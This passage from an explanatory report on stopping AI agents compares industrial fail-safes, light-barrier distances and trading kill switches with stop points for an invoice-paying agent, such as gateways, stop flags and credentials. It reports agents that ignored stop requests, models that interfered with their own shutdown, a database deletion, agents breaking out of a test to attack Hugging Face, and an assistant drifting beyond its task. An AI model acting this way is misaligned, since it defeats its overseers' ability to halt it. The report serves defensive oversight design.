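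Separation does not protect the shutdown system from a deliberate attack. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. According to Perez, it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The controllers had entered a failed safe state, in which a fault in the safety system itself stops the process.

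In a common fail-safe design, power holds the feed valve open against a spring. If the power or the control signal fails, the spring closes the valve, so nobody has to send a stop command. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice in industry, though the standard for these systems does not require it. The European Union's machinery regulation has a related rule that losing power or a network connection must not create a danger, or prevent a machine from stopping if someone has already given the command.

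Fail-safe design causes false stops, since a broken wire can halt a plant that is working normally. It also requires the designer to choose a safe state for each part. The feed valve should close when the power fails, but the cooling pump should keep running, so it may need a backup power supply.

All three parts have office equivalents. For the invoice agent, the sensor could be a small program that compares each payment with the bank's record of earlier ones. The logic could be a limit of three duplicates in a row, and the valve could be a control that refuses further orders from the agent. Three duplicates would cost €4,500, plus up to €9,000 if the company cannot recall the orders waiting at the bank, compared with €75,000 for the manual stop on Friday afternoon.

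The program should read the bank's record rather than the agent's own report of its payments, for the same reason that a plant uses a second pressure sensor. It should also run under a user account that the agent cannot change. A second language model reading the same invoices would be a weaker safeguard, because both models could misread an invoice in the same way.

To make the arrangement fail-safe, the company could give the agent a credential that expires every few minutes unless the checking program renews it. If that program crashes, the agent soon loses access to the bank, whereas with a permanent credential it would keep making payments unchecked. Payments would also stop whenever the checking program has an ordinary technical problem, but an accounts department can usually tolerate that for an hour or two.

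An automatic shutdown can respond only to what it measures. A limit on duplicate payments would miss an agent that pays each invoice once but in the wrong amount. When an alarm leaves the response to people, they can also misjudge its cause. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, several alarms went off for high pressure, but the staff blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

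This method works poorly for the ranking tool when applied weekly. A limit tight enough to catch the fault in its first week would also shut down a fair tool about every third week, because chance often produces an equally uneven split. Running totals over several weeks work better, but they delay the stop.

### How much room a stop needs

Factories often put a light barrier in front of a dangerous machine. When a person breaks the beam, the machine stops. The barrier has to be far enough away for the movement to end before the person reaches it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), or ISO 13855, contains the rules for calculating this distance. In simplified form, the relation is:

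S = K × T + C

S is the distance between the barrier and the danger, K is the speed at which the person approaches, T is the time from when the sensor reacts until the machine no longer poses the danger, and C is an allowance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* sets out the full formula, in which the allowance has two parts. The first covers how far a person can reach past the barrier before it reacts, and the second covers factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

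The standard uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the machine takes half a second to stop, a person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the barrier must stand at least 0.8 metres away, plus the allowance. If the machine takes a full second, the distance is 1.6 metres plus the allowance. Worn brakes lengthen the stopping time, so a machine can become dangerous even though nobody has moved the barrier. Pilz, which sells safety equipment, explains that engineers who measure the response time take the highest of ten readings, since an average would leave people at risk on the slower stops.

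The same calculation can be done with money instead of distance. The loss from a faulty invoice agent is roughly its rate of loss multiplied by the time until someone cuts off its access, plus any payments that cutting off access won't stop. On the Friday in the example, the agent lost €3,000 a minute for 22 minutes, and another €9,000 in payment orders was already waiting at the bank, so the total loss was €66,000 + €9,000 = €75,000.

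The company can also work backwards from the loss it can bear. If that is €30,000, subtracting the €9,000 at the bank and dividing the rest by €3,000 a minute leaves seven minutes. The accountant took 12 minutes just to notice the fault, so cancelling the credential faster would not be enough. The company could detect faults sooner, perhaps with an automatic check, or slow the agent down. At one payment every two minutes, the same 25-minute stopping time would cost €18,750. The agent could still pay 240 invoices in an eight-hour day, which may be all the company needs.

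Or it could allow more time to stop payments by holding them all in its own queue for an hour before sending them to the bank. The accountant's stop at 16:22 would then have caught all the duplicates before any money left. Suppliers would hardly notice the delay.

Two assumptions behind the factory rule are weaker in an office. The first is that speed has a fairly predictable maximum, which holds for the human movements ISO 13855 covers because it excludes running, jumping and falling. An agent's speed depends on its software and can rise sharply after an update, so a company that relies on the factory calculation should use a control outside the agent to limit its speed. The second is that detection is almost immediate. The factory rule counts time from when the sensor reacts, almost as soon as a person breaks the beam, but in an office most of the harm may occur before anyone detects it.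 Holding the ranking tool's rejections for the ten weeks that the bias takes to show would give the recruiter enough time to intervene, but few vacancies could wait that long.

### Silence and the dead-man's device

Railways had to allow for stopping distance long before light barriers existed. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner. On the way he placed detonators, small explosive charges that went off under the wheels of the next train to warn its driver. As trains became faster, guards had to walk further, and the method became impractical. Crews now warn the signaller by radio or telephone. They can also clip a wire across the two rails, which makes the signalling system register a train there and set the signals behind it to danger.

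The old rule book also required the driver to stop after the bang and then proceed cautiously. If he saw no further signal, the absence "must be considered equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal". A guard who had been hurt or delayed could not send another message, so the driver was not allowed to treat silence as permission to carry on.

Office software often follows the opposite rule. A program that sends a payment and receives no reply may send it again. If the bank accepted the first order and only the reply was lost, the program pays the supplier twice. Under the railway's rule, the agent would set that invoice aside and check the bank's records before doing anything more with it. Networks often drop messages, so stopping all payments after every missing reply would be excessive, but several missing replies in a row would justify a halt.

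The recruiter learns nothing from job applicants' silence, but he can still use the rule if he sets up a signal that he expects to receive. The company could count the shortlisted applicants from each group every month and suspend the tool whenever the count is missing. That would prevent a common failure, in which the analyst who ran the check leaves and nobody notices that the reports have stopped.

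A lack of response to a stop request can also be dangerous. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked, but nobody told the passengers. An accountant who presses stop and sees no change on her screen may try other measures, such as freezing the whole bank account, which would also stop payroll. The screen should acknowledge her command immediately and show separately whether the agent has stopped.

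A dead-man's device is meant to stop a train when its driver can no longer act. The driver has to keep pressing a handle or pedal, and the train brakes if he lets go. Because a driver can collapse onto the pedal and keep it down, many trains also require the driver to respond afresh at intervals. The European Union's machinery regulation applies the same idea to machines that must run with a guard open, permitting dangerous movements only while someone keeps operating the control.

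The invoice agent could be set to stop unless someone in the department confirms every 15 minutes that it should continue. After the accountant went home on Friday, it would run for at most another 15 minutes and lose up to €45,000, compared with €11.7 million over the weekend. However, clicking "continue" out of habit would defeat this check, just as a weight on the pedal does. Companies also buy agents partly so that nobody has to supervise them constantly. For an agent that has to work overnight, a fixed cap on the total it can pay before morning would be more practical.

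The ranking tool gains little from such a device, because its recruiter is alert the whole time and still cannot see the fault.

### Cancelling orders in trading

Stock trading resembles paying invoices more than running a railway does, because the harmful action is an order sent from one computer to another. Article 12 of the EU trading rules requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which is the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order.

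ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial-markets regulator, explains that a firm can combine switches with written procedures instead of connecting one button to all its systems. A single decision must still lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any chosen part of them. This requirement resembles the single human action in ISO 13850, but several people may have to carry out the decision. ESMA also suggests gradual procedures where they are needed to avoid disorderly markets.

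The invoice agent needs the same two abilities. If the company labels each payment with the tool that issued it, the accountant can withdraw the agent's payments from the bank's queue without touching the payroll. Without labels, she may have to choose between letting the duplicates through and blocking every payment. For the ranking tool, the unexecuted orders are rejections the company has decided on but not yet sent. The company should be able to cancel those together and should record which version of the tool produced each score, so that it can find the affected applicants later.

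This method can cancel only unexecuted trades and payments. Once a transaction has gone through, the firm has to resell the shares or ask the supplier for its money back.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

That limit can matter quickly, as it did at Knight Capital, a US broker, on 1 August 2012. The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, found that in the first 45 minutes after the market opened, Knight's order router sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 orders a second. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million.

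The fault was that Knight's router did not stop sending orders. The router divided each customer's order into smaller ones for the market. According to Feldman's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an old part of the software had a feature that stopped the server from sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight moved that feature in 2005 and never retested the code. Nobody noticed the problem because Knight no longer meant to use that part of the router. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software but missed one server, and no colleague checked the work. On 1 August, incoming orders activated the old code on that server, which kept sending small orders because it could not detect that the customers' orders had already been filled.

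Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day.

Staff then made the problem worse. They reasonably guessed that the new software was the cause, and tested this while the system was still trading. According to the SEC's order, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That left the old code on all eight servers, and customer orders began to activate it on those seven as well.

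Knight's case shows why rolling back to an earlier version, a common remedy for faulty software, is a poor substitute for stopping the software. A rollback works only if the diagnosis is right and the earlier version is sound. Cutting the router's connection to the market would have required neither, much as a plant's automatic shutdown works whether or not anyone knows why the pressure is high. The accounts department could make Knight's mistake by restoring last month's version of the invoice agent while payments continue. It should halt the agent first and then look for the cause.

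However, a stop would not have removed all of the risk. Courthouse News quotes the SEC's order as finding that when the orders ceased, Knight held a net position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks it had never meant to buy. The router was no longer sending orders, but the firm was not in a safe state because changes in those share prices could still add to its losses.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Among other things, the SEC criticized Knight's weak written procedures for responding to serious incidents and its lack of adequate controls just before orders reached the market. As an example of such a control, the SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A program that counted 212 orders coming in and thousands going out could have blocked the rest within seconds.

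The same comparison would work for the invoice agent. A program between the agent and the bank could check each payment against the list of unpaid invoices and refuse any without a match, including the first duplicate on Friday afternoon. A similar check would be harder to build for the ranking tool, because no list shows which 200 applicants should have reached the recruiter.

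## Where in an AI system a stop takes effect

The accountant's company could halt the invoice agent at other places besides a program between the agent and the bank. Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and proposes a legal duty to maintain a stop at each site where someone can halt an agent. Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded independently. In incidents where a stop was possible but nobody made one, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while for informational and economic harms the gap was more often legal or institutional.

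### Asking the model to stop

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell the model to stop. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her email after she did this. Munirathinam (2026) measured how often such requests work in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's disk space, memory and workload, and were told to stop after their first or second command. None stopped in 40 trials. In half of the trials, the instruction came as a message in the conversation, and the agents mentioned it every time but finished the job anyway. In the other half, it came at the end of a command's output, and they never mentioned it. Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials of the same task.

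Munirathinam then compared requests with enforcement, using six models and a different task. When the agents were only asked to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 trials, 20 of them with Gemini. When the surrounding program detected the halt instruction and ended the run, all 120 stopped. This result is almost true by definition, since a model cannot act through a program that has ended, but it confirms that the method works with real models.

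Several of these models are now old, and newer ones may comply more often. But compliance ranged from never to always, so a company would have to test again whenever its provider changed the model. Munirathinam also cites earlier tests in which some models interfered with their own shutdown. A stop must therefore neither depend on the model's compliance nor wait for it, so the accountant's button should act on software that the agent cannot change.

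### Six stop points outside the model

The table lists stop points from narrowest to broadest, using the invoice agent as the example. A session is one continuous run of the agent.

| Stop point | What halts | What keeps running | How fast it acts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | One payment | The agent and its other payments | At once, if someone sees the payment before it leaves | The accountant |
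| Session or surrounding program | The agent's cycle of requests | Actions already under way, helper agents, scheduled tasks | Within seconds, or after the current action | The accountant or IT staff, if the software has such a control |
| Gateway to the tools | Every new action that passes through it | The model's output of text, and any tool that bypasses the gateway | At the next request | IT staff |
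| Credential | New log-ins to the bank and ledger | Earlier log-ins that are still valid, other credentials, orders the bank has accepted | From seconds to hours | IT staff or the bank |
| Provider's model service | The model's next answer | The surrounding program, actions already requested, any backup model | Within seconds if the company cancels its own key; longer if the provider has to act | The provider, or the company for its own key |
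| Network or host computer | Everything on that connection or machine | Copies on other machines, tools on other firms' servers, orders at the bank | From seconds to minutes | IT staff or a cloud company |

The last column matters most in an emergency. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls whoever has technical control of a stop the "intervention owner", who may not be the technology's developer or owner. For the invoice agent, the intervention owners could include the company's IT department, the software firm, the firm that supplies the model, and the bank. The company needs a list of these owners, with a phone number for each that someone will answer when a stop is needed. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act assumes clearly separated roles and that agents strain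 this assumption.

Feldgoise and colleagues advise choosing the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, which is possible only if the available controls are narrow enough. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Scribner (2026) reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and that the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. On the Friday in the example, the accountant needs an option between the narrowest and the broadest, because halting one request would stop only one duplicate and halting the whole account would presumably stop the company's other agents too.

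For the ranking tool, the most useful stop point is the connection that carries scores to the recruiter's screen. If IT staff cut it, the recruiter can still open and read every application. CSIRO's mode switcher similarly disables the AI component while the rest of the software keeps running. CSIRO notes that how well the work goes then depends on the quality of the other components. For example, a recruiter left with only an unsorted list of 1,000 names will soon want to turn the ranking tool back on.

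### Rejecting one output or ending a session

Many companies build agents with a framework, a ready-made package that supplies the program around the model. Frameworks usually let developers hold an action for human approval, cancel a run, and set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls work in six frameworks, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The main tests used small programs without a model, so only the framework could affect the result.

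Five of the six frameworks can ask for approval before an action. Khan found that in all five, if an agent requested several actions in one step and one of them had to wait for approval, another could still go ahead during the wait. Suppose the invoice agent asks to pay a new supplier and, in the same step, to email that supplier a confirmation. The accountant rejects the payment, but the email has already gone. A faster rejection would not have stopped the email, because the framework completes the other action before it can receive her answer.

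How often this happens depends on whether the model requests several actions together. When Khan ran live models in unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a more natural set of tasks, however, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault could not occur. Khan also searched public bug reports and found none in which a user described an action going ahead while they were deciding. The fault may therefore seldom matter in everyday use.

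Cancelling a run had a similar weakness. In each framework, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the program reported the run as cancelled. If that action were a payment, an accountant who saw "cancelled" on her screen would have no reason to expect it.

Resuming after a pause can also repeat actions the agent has already completed. LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from the beginning, so an agent that paid an invoice earlier in that step may pay it again. Three of the other frameworks record completed work and do not repeat it, so a buyer can reasonably ask for this behavior.

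### A gateway that checks every action

Khan's solution is to put the check outside the framework, in a gateway that every action must pass through before reaching a tool. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents on the widely used Kubernetes system, describes this boundary as the most important point of control because a model's request becomes an action there.

To use the gateway as a stop point, the company stores a stop flag, a value that shows whether the agent may act. The gateway follows a short procedure:

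```
For each action the agent requests:
    read the agent's stop flag, waiting at most 1 second
    if the reading fails:              refuse, and log "no flag"
    if the flag is not exactly "run":  refuse, and log "stopped"
    if the action breaks a set rule:   refuse, and log the rule
    otherwise: carry out the action with the gateway's credential,
               and log the result
```

The gateway allows an action only if the flag's value is exactly "run", so a blank or garbled flag counts as a stop. The gateway, not the agent, holds the bank credential, so the agent cannot pay even if it finds another route. The gateway reads the flag afresh for every action. If it saved each reading for five minutes to reduce traffic, the agent could make ten more payments, worth €15,000, after the accountant had pressed the button. During a stop, the gateway refuses actions instead of queuing them,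 because queued payments would go to the bank as soon as someone lifted the stop.

The rule check lets the gateway block some actions and permit others. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* points out that a list of permitted tools is not enough, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its details. Its example is a command that sets how many copies of a service should run, which is normally routine but stops the service if the number is set to zero. For the invoice agent, the rules would apply to the supplier, the invoice number and the amount.

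Khan's own gateway ties a stop to a particular run of the agent, so on Monday it still blocks a leftover action from Friday's run, even after the company has started a new run. The gateway also won't carry out the same action twice within a run. This would prevent the duplicate that can occur when the agent resumes after a pause, but it would miss the fault in the example if the original payments were part of a run the week before. To catch that fault, the company would have to compare payments across runs.

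In Khan's tests, the gateway blocked all the faults it was designed for and added about a millisecond to each change the agent made. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) also supports placing the stop at this point. There, a rule at the same boundary blocked any change to stored data until the agent had recorded a verification. With the rule, none of 467 changes went through too early, compared with 4.3% without it. The agent completed 49% of its tasks with the rule and 46% without it, so the rule did not noticeably hinder the agent's work.

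A gateway stops only what passes through it, so if a developer forgets to connect a payment tool, the stop flag won't affect that tool. Khan has the operating system block every network connection except the one to the gateway. The forgotten tool then fails with an error message the first time someone uses it, rather than working unnoticed until an emergency. Tools that write to shared files need a separate block. Neither block stops tools that run on a provider's servers, such as Anthropic's web search.

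### When the gateway cannot read the flag

Refusing an action when the flag is unreadable is a form of fail-safe design, like a valve that a spring closes when the power fails. The drawback, as with the valve, is that a failure in the service that stores the flags stops every agent that depends on it. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway of this kind, which denies all tool calls across the system until its checking engine recovers.

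If a check in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) crashes, the action goes ahead, so that a bug in the check does not block legitimate work. This is sensible for a check that mainly improves the quality of an agent's work, but a poor choice for an emergency stop.

If the gateway blocked payments whenever the flag service was down, an hour's outage would delay 120 of the invoice agent's payments, which suppliers would barely notice. If the gateway let payments through, duplicates could cost €180,000 in the same hour. An outage and duplicate payments could easily occur together, since a network failure that cuts off the flag service may also block the bank's replies and lead the agent to pay twice.

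A company with twenty agents has more to lose from a general halt, especially if some of them answer customers. It could run the flag service on two machines, or let agents that only read documents continue without a flag. It could also let the gateway rely on its last reading of the flag for up to a minute. That would prevent a halt during brief interruptions, but for the invoice agent it would risk about two payments, or €3,000.

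The check is rarely too slow. The gateway in *Governed MCP* handles only about 2.8 calls a second in one configuration, because it queries a language model about each call, but an agent making two payments a minute needs far less than that. Khan's gateway, which only compares stored values, can handle about 12,000 calls a second.

### Credentials, the model service and the network

Cancelling a credential works even if the agent has bypassed the gateway, because the bank itself refuses the agent's requests. It may not work immediately, though, because many services exchange a credential for a token, a temporary pass that they accept until it expires. Cancelling the credential prevents the agent from getting a new token, but the old one may remain valid for another hour. IT staff should find out in advance how long the bank's tokens last and whether the bank can revoke them early. The agent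 also needs its own credential, because cancelling one it shares with the payroll software would also stop payroll.

Cutting off the model prevents the agent from choosing new actions. The company can cancel its key to the model service, or the provider can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did for all users in June 2026. Neither step stops the surrounding program, which may still carry out payments the model has requested. Some programs also switch automatically to a backup model from another provider. Cancelling the key also cuts off the company's other tools that use it.

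The broadest option is to disconnect or shut down the computer that runs the agent. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. A company that rents its computers from a cloud firm must use that firm's controls instead. Cutting the electricity may not stop the agent, because data centres can have backup power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. The paper is about governments trying to stop a runaway system, but the same generators would also keep a workplace agent running.

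Shutting down the computer may also erase whatever the agent held in memory, including the only record of a half-finished payment. A shutdown makes sense when the narrower stops have failed or when nobody can tell which program is causing the harm.

### How the stop point changes the loss

The stopping time has four parts:

stopping time = detection + decision + action + spread

Spread is the time harmful actions continue after someone carries out the stop. Suppose that on another Friday the accountant takes 20 minutes to notice the duplicates and ten more to get agreement for a stop. An administrator then needs one minute to carry it out. The bank executes each order as it arrives, so none are waiting there. If the administrator cancels the credential just after the agent obtains a token valid for an hour, payments continue for another 60 minutes. If he sets the stop flag instead, the gateway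 refuses the next payment.

| | Cancelling the credential | Refusal at the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Decision | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Action | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Spread | 60 minutes | None |
| Stopping time | 91 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Duplicate payments | 182 | 62 |
| Loss | €273,000 | €93,000 |

The accountant and the administrator work equally fast in both cases, so the €180,000 difference comes from the choice of stop point. This figure assumes the worst case, in which the agent obtained its one-hour token just before the stop. If the token had half an hour left, the total loss would be €183,000. A company that cannot build a gateway could ask its bank for tokens that last five minutes, which would limit the loss to €108,000.

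Setting the flag twice as fast would save only one payment. Once the spread is gone, detection takes 20 of the remaining 31 minutes, so the company should work on shortening detection next.

The ranking tool's output spreads through copies. If the recruiter has exported last week's ranking to a spreadsheet, he can keep using it long after IT staff have cut off the tool.

### Throttling, pausing, isolating and terminating

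A stop can be partial. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on AI agents. The report includes an interruptibility principle, which requires that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of doing so.

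Under the principle, developers must build the controls outside the agent's own reasoning and offer measures ranging from throttling and pausing to isolation and termination. Deployers must decide how serious a problem has to be before each measure applies. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs must halt the agent and, where necessary, reverse its effects. This may be the deployer, the platform provider or both.

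Most of this division is sensible, but the duty to reverse effects is hard to assign. Although the software firm may run the invoice agent on its own servers, only the accountant's company can ask a supplier to return the money. The two firms should assign this duty in their contract.

Throttling means slowing the agent down. At one payment every two minutes, the ten minutes spent on the decision would cost €7,500 instead of €30,000. Throttling is useful early on, when someone suspects a fault but nobody has confirmed it and some payments are urgent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends permanent rate limits for each agent, tool and session, which would slow a faulty agent even before anyone noticed the fault.

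A pause leaves the agent's access in place. Isolation cuts the agent off from the bank, the ledger and other agents but leaves its program running so IT staff can examine it. This is useful if they suspect an attacker, because shutting the program down might destroy the evidence. Termination ends the program, and termination becomes deactivation if staff also remove the agent's access.

Staff don't have to work through these measures in order. With €3,000 leaving the account every minute, the accountant should go straight to a pause.

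Throttling would not help with the ranking tool, because the bias affects the same share of applicants at any speed. Isolation is more useful. The tool could keep scoring applicants and send the scores to an analyst, while the recruiter read the applications without seeing the scores. After several weeks, the company could compare the recruiter's shortlists with the tool's.

### Agents that are too fast or too widely spread

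Some critics doubt that stops like these can work at all. Smith (2026), in the TechRadar opinion piece *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, declares the kill switch dead and favours containment. One difficulty is that agents delegate work. According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), stopping distributed agents requires a reliable record of every sub-process they have started or handed to others, and perhaps automated overseers that react faster than people can. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that none of the tools proposed for containing networks of agents is mature enough to use with confidence.

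The critics are right that a person can be too slow to stop an AI system. Nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds the agent at PocketOS took to delete a database. Only a limit set beforehand, such as a gateway rule against deletion, could have helped. For slower faults, an automatic check can set the stop flag, so the stopping time no longer includes the time a person needs to notice the fault and decide to stop the system.

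The argument from distribution is weaker in an office. An agent may have helpers on many machines, but all their payments have to reach the bank, and a gateway in front of the bank can refuse those payments without a list of the helpers. An attack in July 2026 provides some support for this approach. About 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face noticed the attack and ended it before anyone there knew who was behind it. OpenAI took another four days to identify the agents as its own. Hugging Face could stop the agents because it controlled the systems under attack, though it could not prevent the initial damage.

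A system made up of several agents is harder to stop safely when the agents pass faulty work to each other. Suppose one agent reads invoices, another approves them and another pays them. If the reading agent gets the amounts wrong, stopping only that agent leaves the wrong amounts with the other two. Stopping all three also delays the correct payments.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, try to avoid this choice by recording which agent has used which output. After an alert, their system follows the record forward to isolate work that relied on the faulty output, and backward to narrow down the cause. Their experiments included 1,832 runs on a test system and 161 in a physical smart home. On the main test system and in the smart home, Airlock blocked every faulty action that followed an alert. It cannot block actions taken before the alert, and a smart home is much simpler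 than an accounts department, but the result shows that a selective stop is feasible.

The objection to rollback is largely correct. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the most demanding intervention to support, because the system needs saved checkpoints and a compensating action for every change that has already taken effect. Restoring Friday's checkpoint would not recover any money, and the agent might repeat the payments it had made since then because it would no longer have a record of them. Undoing completed actions is a separate task, which people can begin once the agent has stopped.

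The disagreement is partly about what "kill switch" means. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, whom Hall also interviewed, describes it as "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate and safely degrade a system. Refusing payments at a gateway and cancelling credentials fit that description, and they are also forms of containment. The critics' case is strongest against a company that relies on a single button, or whose agent has gained access that nobody knows about. Vermeer considers a global cutoff almost impossible, but thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. The accountant's company can keep its own problem local by giving the agent access only to the bank and the ledger, and blocking its route to the open internet.

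## Who may stop the system and what triggers a stop

A stop flag has no effect until a person or program sets it. On the first Friday in the invoice example, waiting for the finance director to agree cost €24,000. The company could have avoided most of that by deciding beforehand what evidence justifies a stop and who may act on it.

### Kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Invoice agent | Ranking tool | Main weakness |
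|---|---|---|---|
| A person's report | A clerk or a supplier notices a duplicate | A recruiter or an applicant questions a ranking | Comes late, or never if nobody can see the fault |
| A monitor's alert | A program flags a payment that resembles an earlier one | A program flags a vacancy where one group got almost no places | Someone has to read it and judge it |
| A hard limit | Three duplicates in a row, €200,000 in an hour or four payments in a minute | Fewer than 80 of the 200 weekly places for either group | Misses any fault that stays within the limit |
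| Loss of a regular "alive" signal | The checking program has not reported for two minutes | The monthly count by group has not arrived | Ordinary technical problems also stop the tool |
| An outside order | The bank, the provider or a court demands a halt | A court or a regulator demands a halt | May come without warning or reasons |

An alert and a hard limit can use the same measurement, but an alert lets a person decide whether to stop the tool, while a hard limit stops it directly. For example, the checking program could alert the accountant after one duplicate and halt the agent after three.

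The company also has to choose a limit that fits the fault. A cap on speed suits a fault like Knight Capital's, but on that Friday the agent paid duplicates at its usual speed and in its usual amounts. A cap on its speed or hourly total would have caught nothing unless it also blocked normal work, so only a limit on duplicates would have helped.

An "alive" signal works like a train's dead-man's device, except that a program can send it. Perez describes proposals to build this into computer chips, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their authorisation. He notes that the value of such a mechanism depends on who decides whether to renew the authorisation, and on what evidence. The same is true in an office. The checking program should send its signal only after comparing the latest payments with the bank's records, because a signal that shows only that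 the program is running gives no information about the payments.

An outside order may leave the company little time to act and no findings to evaluate. A US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take one of the models down. A business using the models would have had even less warning. Other orders concern the workplace tool itself. In 2020, an Italian court held that the algorithm Deliveroo used to rank its riders was discriminatory and had to change.

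### Faults that show only in totals

In one of Perez's scenarios, an assistant drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step justifies a stop. The invoice agent might first correct a typing error in a supplier's address, then update the phone number, and some weeks later change the bank details. A monitor that compares each week with the previous one would detect little change. The monitor should instead compare the agent's actions with a fixed starting point, such as the actions the company approved when it introduced the agent.

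The ranking tool has a steady bias of about six places a week, but random variation makes it hard to detect. The company can count places over a longer period and suspend the tool if either group's share falls too far below half. A fair tool would cross each limit in the table in about 5% of periods.

| Period | Limit (places short of half) | Chance that the biased tool crosses it | Average places lost by then |
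|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 13 | 15% | 6 |
| 5 weeks | 28 | 57% | 30 |
| 10 weeks | 40 | 85% | 60 |
| 20 weeks | 56 | 99% | 120 |

Longer periods work better because the effect of the bias grows in proportion to the number of weeks, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. After one week, the bias accounts for 6 places and chance typically for about 6. After ten weeks, the bias accounts for 60 and chance typically for about 20.

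Every check is another chance for a false alarm. Over five ten-week periods, a fair tool has about a 22% chance of crossing the limit at least once, and recalculating the total every week would produce even more false alarms. If the company raised the ten-week limit from 40 places to 60, a fair tool would cross it only about three times in a thousand, but the check would miss the biased tool about half the time. A sensible compromise is to have an analyst investigate at 40 places and to suspend the tool automatically at 60.

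Without waiting ten weeks, the company could test the tool with paired applications, as Gao and colleagues did with language models. The two applicants in each pair are equally qualified by design, so differences between real applicants no longer obscure the bias. The company can also run thousands of pairs without rejecting any real applicants. However, the test detects only the bias it is designed to detect. A tool that treats names equally may still penalise people from certain postcodes, so the company also needs the totals for real applicants.

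### How sure to be before stopping

An alarm seldom proves a fault, so whether to stop depends on how much harm would come from stopping needlessly and from leaving a faulty system running. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the fault is real. Let C be the loss from a needless stop, and L the loss that a justified stop avoids, minus the loss from the disruption it causes.

If the company stops, it wastes C whenever there is no fault, so the expected waste is (1 − p) × C. If it carries on, it loses L whenever there is a fault, so the expected loss is p × L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when:

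p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, and therefore:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the accountant sees a possible duplicate and would need 32 minutes to be certain. If the fault is real, the agent will pay out another €96,000 in that time. If it is not, stopping the agent will cost €4,000 in staff time and late fees. She should stop the agent if she thinks the probability of a fault is above 4,000 / (4,000 + 96,000), or 4%.

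With a threshold this low, it can be right to stop the agent at every alarm even if most alarms are false. Suppose the agent develops a fault on one day in 200, and the checking program raises an alarm on 90% of faulty days and 1% of normal ones. Over 2,000 days, it would raise nine alarms on the ten faulty days and about 20 on the 1,990 normal days. Nine of the 29 alarms, or 31%, would be real. That is far above the 4% threshold, so the accountant should halt the agent at every alarm unless she can quickly rule out a fault.

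The threshold changes with the kind of stop and the day:

| Situation | C | L | Stop if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | €4,000 | €96,000 | 4% |
| A short pause that costs less | €500 | €96,000 | 0.5% |
| A stop that blocks only half the duplicates | €4,000 | €48,000 | 7.7% |
| A day on which many invoices fall due | €24,000 | €96,000 | 20% |

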